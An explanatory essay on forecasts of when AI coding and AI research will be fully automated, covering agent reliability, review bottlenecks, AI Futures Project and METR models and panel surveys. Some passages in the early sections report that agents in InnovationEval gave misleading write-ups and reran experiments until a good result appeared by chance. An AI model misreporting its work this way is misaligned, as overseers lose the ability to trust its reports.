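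An agent can become more capable without becoming much more dependable. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. The team measured four aspects of reliability:

- whether an agent gets the same result each time
- whether it copes with small changes in its environment
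- whether it can tell if it has succeeded
- whether its failures are recoverable

An agent with 70% accuracy may always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, or it may have a 30% chance of failing on any task. Narayanan says the second kind of agent is close to useless for deployment. That seems too strong for work with a trustworthy test that is easy to run, because three independent attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success. But a lab can't make several attempts at a large training run and keep the one that works.

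Small error rates also compound over a long job. If a training run involves 200 decisions, any of which could ruin it, an agent that makes each one correctly 99% of the time has only a 13% chance of getting all 200 right. At 99.9%, the chance is 82%.

In practice, few mistakes ruin a whole run, because labs regularly save copies of the model and can return to an earlier one. The amount of compute lost then depends on how quickly someone notices the mistake. On a thousand chips, a mistake that goes unnoticed for three weeks wastes about 500,000 chip-hours, while one caught within an hour wastes at most 1,000. An agent's ability to recognize its own failures may therefore matter more than its error rate, and the misleading write-ups in InnovationEval are a bad sign.

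Anthropic's essay partly answers this argument by noting that the trend in METR's time horizon looks the same at an 80% success rate as at 50%, so the tasks that agents complete fairly dependably are getting longer at a similar pace. But 80% is still far below the reliability that a costly run needs. Karpathy, who now delegates nearly all his coding, still said in March that agents sometimes do nonsensical things, and that the system stops being useful if he pushes it too far.

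### Checking the work

If an engineer spent an eighth of the week reviewing code in 2024, reviewing eight times as much code with the same care would take the whole week. Anthropic itself says human review has become a bottleneck. Willison, who is enthusiastic about agents, finds that the bottleneck has moved to testing and that software has become harder to evaluate.

Owen and Bye make the same objection about research results. The agents' write-ups in InnovationEval were misleading, so people had to check everything, which Owen and Bye think makes using AI for research less valuable. Checking a result can take longer than checking code, since a reviewer may have to read the agent's reasoning to find out that it reran an experiment until it got a good result by chance.

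Checking work can also take much less effort than doing it. Karpathy points out that someone may try 10,000 ideas to find one that makes a model train better, but a reviewer only has to test that one. This helps when one trustworthy number is enough to judge a change, but not when the change doesn't affect current scores and makes the training code harder to maintain.

AI can do some of the code review, but Anthropic's automated reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Unlike poor research taste, weak checking could delay the Automated Coder, because a lab that can't trust its agents' code still needs people who can read it.

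### How many agents one person can direct

Anthropic argues that research would speed up even if AI never acquired good taste. It estimates that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If people did only that and Claude did the rest, each person could steer far more work, up to 20 times as much if setting direction were 5% of the total. Narayanan's three layers, by contrast, imply a limit of 1.5 times. Much of the disagreement is about how much of the deciding and checking can be handed to agents.

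Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading lab's effective workforce will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, and that nearly all of it will be AI. If a lab had 5,000 people and 200,000 agents, each person would have to direct 40 agents. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were each running about three, assuming the agents worked the same hours as people.

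The number that one person can keep busy depends on how long an agent works alone and how long the person then needs to check the result and give new instructions:

agents per person = 1 + (time working alone ÷ time per check)

Karpathy described a programmer whose agents each work for about 20 minutes at a time. The table includes that working time and a much longer one. The checking times are illustrative.

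| Agent works alone for | Time per check | Agents per person |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 2 minutes | 11 |
| 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 3 |
| 6.5 hours | 10 minutes | 40 |
| 6.5 hours | 1 hour | 7 or 8 |

Longer time horizons let one person direct more agents, but only if checking each agent's work stays quick. To direct 40 agents, a person would have to judge six and a half hours of each agent's work in ten minutes. That is plausible for a speedup that a test can confirm, but much less plausible for an investigation into why a model got worse.

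### Far off, or near but limited

In October 2025 Karpathy was among those who thought full automation was far off. By March 2026 he was predicting that all the leading labs would use swarms of agents to improve their models, with people contributing "on the edges" if at all. In a post on X that Kahn quotes, he wrote that getting there was "just engineering". These statements are hard to reconcile with the view that automated research engineering is ten years away, though he could still expect agents to take a decade to do everything an employee does.

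Narayanan thinks self-improving AI is achievable in the lab but would have limited immediate effects. Factories took 40 years to reorganize around electricity, he notes, and he expects the economy to need decades to adapt to AI. This is weak evidence about the labs, which build the agents and reorganized their own coding around them in under two years. His more relevant argument is that near-term self-improvement would mostly raise speed and efficiency, which a computer can measure, while creativity would lag.

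In 2026, he and Sayash Kapoor, his co-author on *AI as Normal Technology*, still think the main obstacles lie outside coding. But most of the collaborators who made predictions for the study by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues underestimated agents' engineering ability, wrongly expecting them to get stuck on technical errors.

When Owen and Bye describe AI as far from automating AI research, they mean its present abilities, not how long automation will take. They call recent progress "exceptionally fast" and give no date. Researchers can also worry about automated research without believing it is close. According to Exploring ChatGPT's *AI Isn’t Just Improving*, 20 of 25 researchers in one set of interviews ranked automated research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they disagreed about when it would come.

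In *Import AI 455*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and co-author of its essay, thinks the first demonstration of a model training its own successor from start to finish could come within a year or two, at least below the frontier. He expects frontier models to be harder because they cost far more and depend on a lot of people working extremely hard. Narayanan could accept this forecast without changing his position. He thinks a system that generates small changes, tests them automatically and keeps those that work might count as self-improving AI, but would be little more than a search for better settings.

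## Forecasts of when coding will be fully automated

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed forecasts of full coding automation based on evidence about coding agents. It pushed its forecast dates back by several years in December 2025, then moved them earlier in 2026. In August 2026, its three forecasters had median dates of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 for the Automated Coder milestone. Other models and panels mostly give later dates, but usually for broader milestones.

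### From benchmark scores to a superhuman coder

The forecast behind *AI 2027* combined two methods. Lifland and Jurkovic preferred the one that started from RE-Bench, the set of short AI research tasks. They extrapolated agents' scores to estimate when agents would reach the benchmark's practical ceiling. They then estimated how long AI progress would take to close each remaining gap, such as working without ready-made tests or handling several projects at once, and added up these times. They shortened the total because they expected AI to speed up research along the way.

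Suppose agents reach the ceiling in mid-2026, and the gaps would take 24 months to close at the 2025 pace of progress. If AI makes research 1.5 times as fast on average, the gaps take 16 months and the superhuman coder arrives in late 2027. If half of the gaps take three times as long, it arrives in early 2029. Benchmark scores therefore determined only the forecast's starting point. The rest depended on the forecasters' judgements about the gaps, for which they had very little data.

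The other method extrapolated METR's time horizon, at an 80% success rate, to the length a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic thought 1.5-month tasks would be long enough, while Lifland thought the tasks would have to be 10 years long.

Jurkovic's median date for the superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who worked on the same forecast, had a median of 2033. Lifland's median was later than the December 2028 date his model produced because he allowed for mistakes he hadn't thought of.

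None of these medians was 2027, which made the title of *AI 2027* confusing. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think the milestone will probably come after 2029. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading the scenario as a fast case, at roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

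### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the forecast's model. One target was a curve to which the forecasters gave about 40% of the weight in their time horizon method. On this curve, the horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then:

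4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value, so the curve would reach a superhuman coder by early 2029 even if today's agents could barely do anything. One reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date was still in mid-2026. The forecasters also treated the 10% as certain, although it was one of the numbers that most affected the forecast.

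The critique also faulted how the model handled AI's effect on research speed. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was already 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI had sped it up by only 3 to 30%. A graph that the project had shared widely as its prediction didn't come from the model.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication. He agreed that the graph did not represent the model, dropped one of his arguments for the accelerating curve and added uncertainty about the 10% in a revised version. He still disagreed with titotal about method, arguing that a forecaster has to choose some curve and that reasons for expecting acceleration count even when the data can't confirm it.

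Later data do not clearly favour either side. On the disputed curve, the horizon would be doubling about every 2.5 months by November 2026. METR's latest figure for the doubling time, at a 50% success rate, is about 3.6 months. Growth has sped up from the earlier trend of doubling every seven months, as the forecasters expected, but by less than their curve predicted.

### Later in December, earlier in April

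In December 2025 the project replaced its model and began forecasting the Automated Coder instead of the superhuman coder. The new model uses time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) an Automated Coder would need, then projects when a leading lab would have that much.

The new forecasting model's dates were three to five years later, even though the new milestone was easier to reach. This was mainly because the expected speedup from partial automation was smaller, not because coding agents had been disappointing. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had found that time horizons were doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024, though without the very large jump he had thought possible.

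The AI Futures Project next revised its forecasts in April 2026, mostly because of coding evidence. It had new results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and an updated set of METR tasks on which the time horizon trend was steeper. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

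A simplified calculation shows how much each of these two changes matters. If an agent's 80% horizon is now one hour, it needs about 12.6 doublings to reach three working years, or 6,000 hours. At 5.5 months per doubling, that takes 69 months. Reaching one working year takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at the faster rate of four months per doubling. About two thirds of the 25 months saved come from the measured trend, and the rest from Kokotajlo changing his mind about what the milestone requires. His actual median moved by about 18 months.

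| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Less speedup expected before full automation |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Estimates of coding uplift, revenue and the overall pace of AI |

The project also compares events with its own scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Kokotajlo calculates that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. The comparison covers much more than coding, including how prominent AI is in public opinion, so it is only indirect evidence about engineers' work.

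### The uplift model of August 2026

For the August update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they track the amount above 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate. The time until the Automated Coder is then:

months = doubling time × log₂((uplift at the milestone − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

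Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of 5 months for the uplift minus 1. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, the doublings take about 21 months, which would put the milestone in May 2028.

The uplift could be as high as 20 at a milestone where agents alone only match engineers alone, because a lab that has both can give each the work it does best, and agents good enough to replace engineers on the hardest coding would be far faster on the rest. The estimate from the project's full model is 32. Kokotajlo lowered it to 20 because that model doesn't account for the possibility of using AI for coding in less efficient ways than people work.

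The table shows how the date changes with other inputs.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | Uplift at the milestone | Months needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | 42 | Early 2030 |
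| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The starting uplift is uncertain because no good measurement exists. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the lower result from METR's second trial, as roughly the minimum, and also considers the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Starting from 1.04 would put the milestone in spring 2030.

The doubling time is even less certain. Anthropic's staff surveys gave an uplift of 1.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 for Claude Mythos Preview about seven months later. The amount above 1 grew twelvefold, which implies a doubling time of about 2 months. Adjusting for Mythos Preview's unusually high capability raises this to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. The two surveys aren't closely comparable, because the earlier one covered only some of the heaviest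 users of Claude Code, and the project compares the earlier survey's median with a geometric mean from the later one.

Lifland and colleagues argue that exaggeration by staff would matter little unless it had grown over time. That holds if staff overstate the amount by which their speedup exceeds 1 by a constant factor, but not if they overstate their whole speed, as developers did in METR's first trial. Dividing both answers by 1.5, the error in that trial, would reduce the earlier one from 1.25 to 0.83, meaning that AI was slowing people down. The amount above 1 would then start out negative, so it would have no doubling time.

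A broader survey of technical workers by METR suggests slower growth. The median respondent thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. The value added by AI thus rose from 30% to 100%, which implies a doubling time of about 7 months, but the expected rise to 150% implies about 20 months. AI would make their work 20 times as valuable in 2028 if the past trend continued, or in 2033 if growth continued at the rate they expect. Respondents were estimating the value of their work, not their coding speed, and few of them work at frontier labs.

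### Why time horizons are a weaker anchor

The AI Futures Project prefers uplift to time horizon partly because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the project doubts that any finite value would be enough. In 2025, the time horizon Lifland required was 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, a difference of 6.3 doublings, or 28 months if each doubling takes 4.5 months. In the August model, raising the required uplift from 10 to 40 delays the milestone by only about 11 months.

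Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier. An agent that can organize a three-month project may need few new skills to organize a six-month one. If so, the horizon would grow faster and faster. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* reports that changing this one assumption in the December model could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

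A time horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 agents would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Its prediction for the 90% horizon was more like hours or days. A forecaster could get very different dates for the same agents depending on which figure they used.

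Evaluators can measure time horizons by running tests, which is an advantage over the uplift method. The uplift method needs a less speculative endpoint, but its starting point comes largely from surveys and guesses. Changing the estimate of present uplift from 1.04 to 4 moves the forecast date by about two and a half years, so the method hasn't removed much of the uncertainty.

### Why the August forecasters disagreed

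The project's third method uses revenue. So far, the leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. They expect revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to between five- and sevenfold. This is the least direct of the three methods because revenue depends on prices, marketing and chip supply as well as on how well agents code.

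With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three methods and the same model of compute and research converted them into dates. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have subconsciously picked values that confirmed their views, though they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift inputs.

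| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo followed the full model closely. His median is six months earlier than the date from the simple uplift calculation because in the full model agents speed up their own improvement and uplift grows faster near the milestone. Lifland pushed his date later to allow for unknown errors and a possible shortage of training data. Halstead lowered the model's chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, partly because agents' honesty and judgement might improve more slowly than their technical skill, which could hold back uplift.

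Much of the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts comes from intuition, or what the AI Futures Project calls a "pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo finds it natural that progress in coding agents leads to an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer. Both have seen the same benchmark results, so more results may not settle the disagreement.

### The November revision

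Forecasts changed much more in response to METR's report that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that every forecaster now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. In August, even Kokotajlo gave such a system only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. It would have to do the coding as well as choose the experiments, so the new forecast implies that coding will probably be fully automated by the end of 2027 too.

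The update uses METR's figures to estimate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been less than 4% in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. The forecasters concluded that their model had predicted progress that was too slow, and they tried several other ways to estimate the date.

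| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its work Claude leads | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |

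The model that had just failed to predict the acceleration gives the earliest date. Its dates moved later when the forecasters also required its runs to match an estimated speedup of 1.2 in May. The latest date comes from extending staff estimates of uplift, the method closest to the August calculation, though the forecasters think its assumption of exponential growth may be too cautious.

The revision also depends heavily on METR's uncertain estimate of the acceleration. If the true figure were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's 80% share would amount to a speedup of 1.24, which would have been much less surprising under the August model. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats the findings as a strong reason to expect full automation sooner, but notes that the cause could be a larger coding uplift than expected, better performance on other research tasks or something else.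 The acceleration is therefore weak evidence of how close agents are to doing all of the coding.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings and later decided that people were reacting too quickly. Tadepalli thinks a likely cause of the speedup is the compute Anthropic spends on experiments, as distinct from training compute, which METR ruled out. If so, part of the speedup would have come from more chips rather than better agents, and forecasts that extrapolate it as if AI caused all of it would give dates that are too early.

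Some people who expect rapid progress were more cautious than the new forecast. Mowshowitz (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also argues that much of the revision was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting fast internal progress for months.

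### METR's simpler model

In February 2026 Kwa built a model for METR with 8 inputs instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. It forecasts when AI will have automated 99% of AI research and development, and its median is 2032. It treats coding and research taste as one kind of work. By Amdahl's law, if AI has automated a fraction *f* of the work:

uplift = 1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

Kwa estimated that *f* was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which gives an uplift of 1.33 to 2. If *f* were 99%, the uplift would be 100. In the model, *f* never reaches 100%, so AI doesn't have to master the last and hardest tasks.

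As effective compute grows, *f* follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly the same assumption as in the August uplift model. On such a curve, the ratio of automated to human work, *f* ÷ (1 − *f*), grows exponentially, and that ratio equals uplift minus 1. The two models differ mainly in how fast uplift grows. Kwa assumes that effective compute grows 13-fold a year in early 2026. At that rate, his range of inputs implies that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 to 14 months. Kokotajlo's 5 months is at the fast end of that range.

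A doubling time of 9 months is near the middle. At that rate, going from a third of the work automated in January 2026 (an uplift of 1.5) to 99% would take about 7.6 doublings, or until late 2031. An uplift of 20, Kokotajlo's figure for the Automated Coder, would come around the end of 2029. Much of the apparent gap between 2028 and 2032 is therefore due to METR's higher target. These calculations ignore later changes in compute growth and any speedup from AI, both of which Kwa's full model includes.

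Kwa made several assumptions he considers conservative, including that AI's progress on automation never speeds up on its own. He still thinks that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. But he spent only about 15 hours on the model, based its inputs on educated guesses and put little weight on the exact year. He also doubts that anyone could usefully test the model on past data, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

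### Panels and company targets

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), got much later dates. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

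An AI that could do all of a lab's coding might still be far from matching good lawyers, teachers and managers. A panellist could therefore expect an Automated Coder in 2028 and still answer 2050. Tadepalli similarly says that people with long timelines often think progress outside AI research will depend on hard-to-collect data. The panel also answered in April and May, before the latest models and METR's report on Anthropic. Its results are good evidence that many informed people expect broad automation to take decades, but they don't give a date for automating coding.

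OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is closer to the milestone of automating AI research engineering, and it falls within the range of the August forecasts. But companies choose targets partly to motivate staff and attract investors, and OpenAI has given no probability of meeting this one. It can also decide what counts as success, as it did with its research intern.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes a more modest forecast. It predicts that AI in early 2027 will make research engineering at frontier labs about twice as fast, and that agents will succeed more often than not at tasks that would take one of a lab's own engineers a full day if that engineer didn't know the project well. If agents fell short of this, the 2027 dates for full automation would be very hard to defend.

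### Forecasts that share evidence

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians from November 2027 to January 2030 | Uplift estimates, time horizons, revenue |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company target |
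| METR, February 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | Median of 2032 | Compute growth and estimates of current automation |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | Top-tenth performance in all mainly non-physical occupations | Medians of 2047 and 2050 | Panellists' judgement |

Several of these forecasts depend on the same evidence and would be wrong together if it were wrong. The *AI 2027* forecast, the project's later models and Greenblatt's 2025 estimates all used METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo then drew on Greenblatt's private estimate of uplift to choose his starting value, and on Greenblatt's opinion to set the doubling time. METR (2026) describes Kwa's model as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, so the two share a structure, although Kwa deliberately left out time horizons.

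The reactions of November 2026 are even less independent. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra, Davidson and the AI Futures Project all responded to the same partly redacted report on one company, and Cotra thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for help or comments. Their agreement shows that people who follow the subject took the report seriously, but it adds little to the report's evidence.
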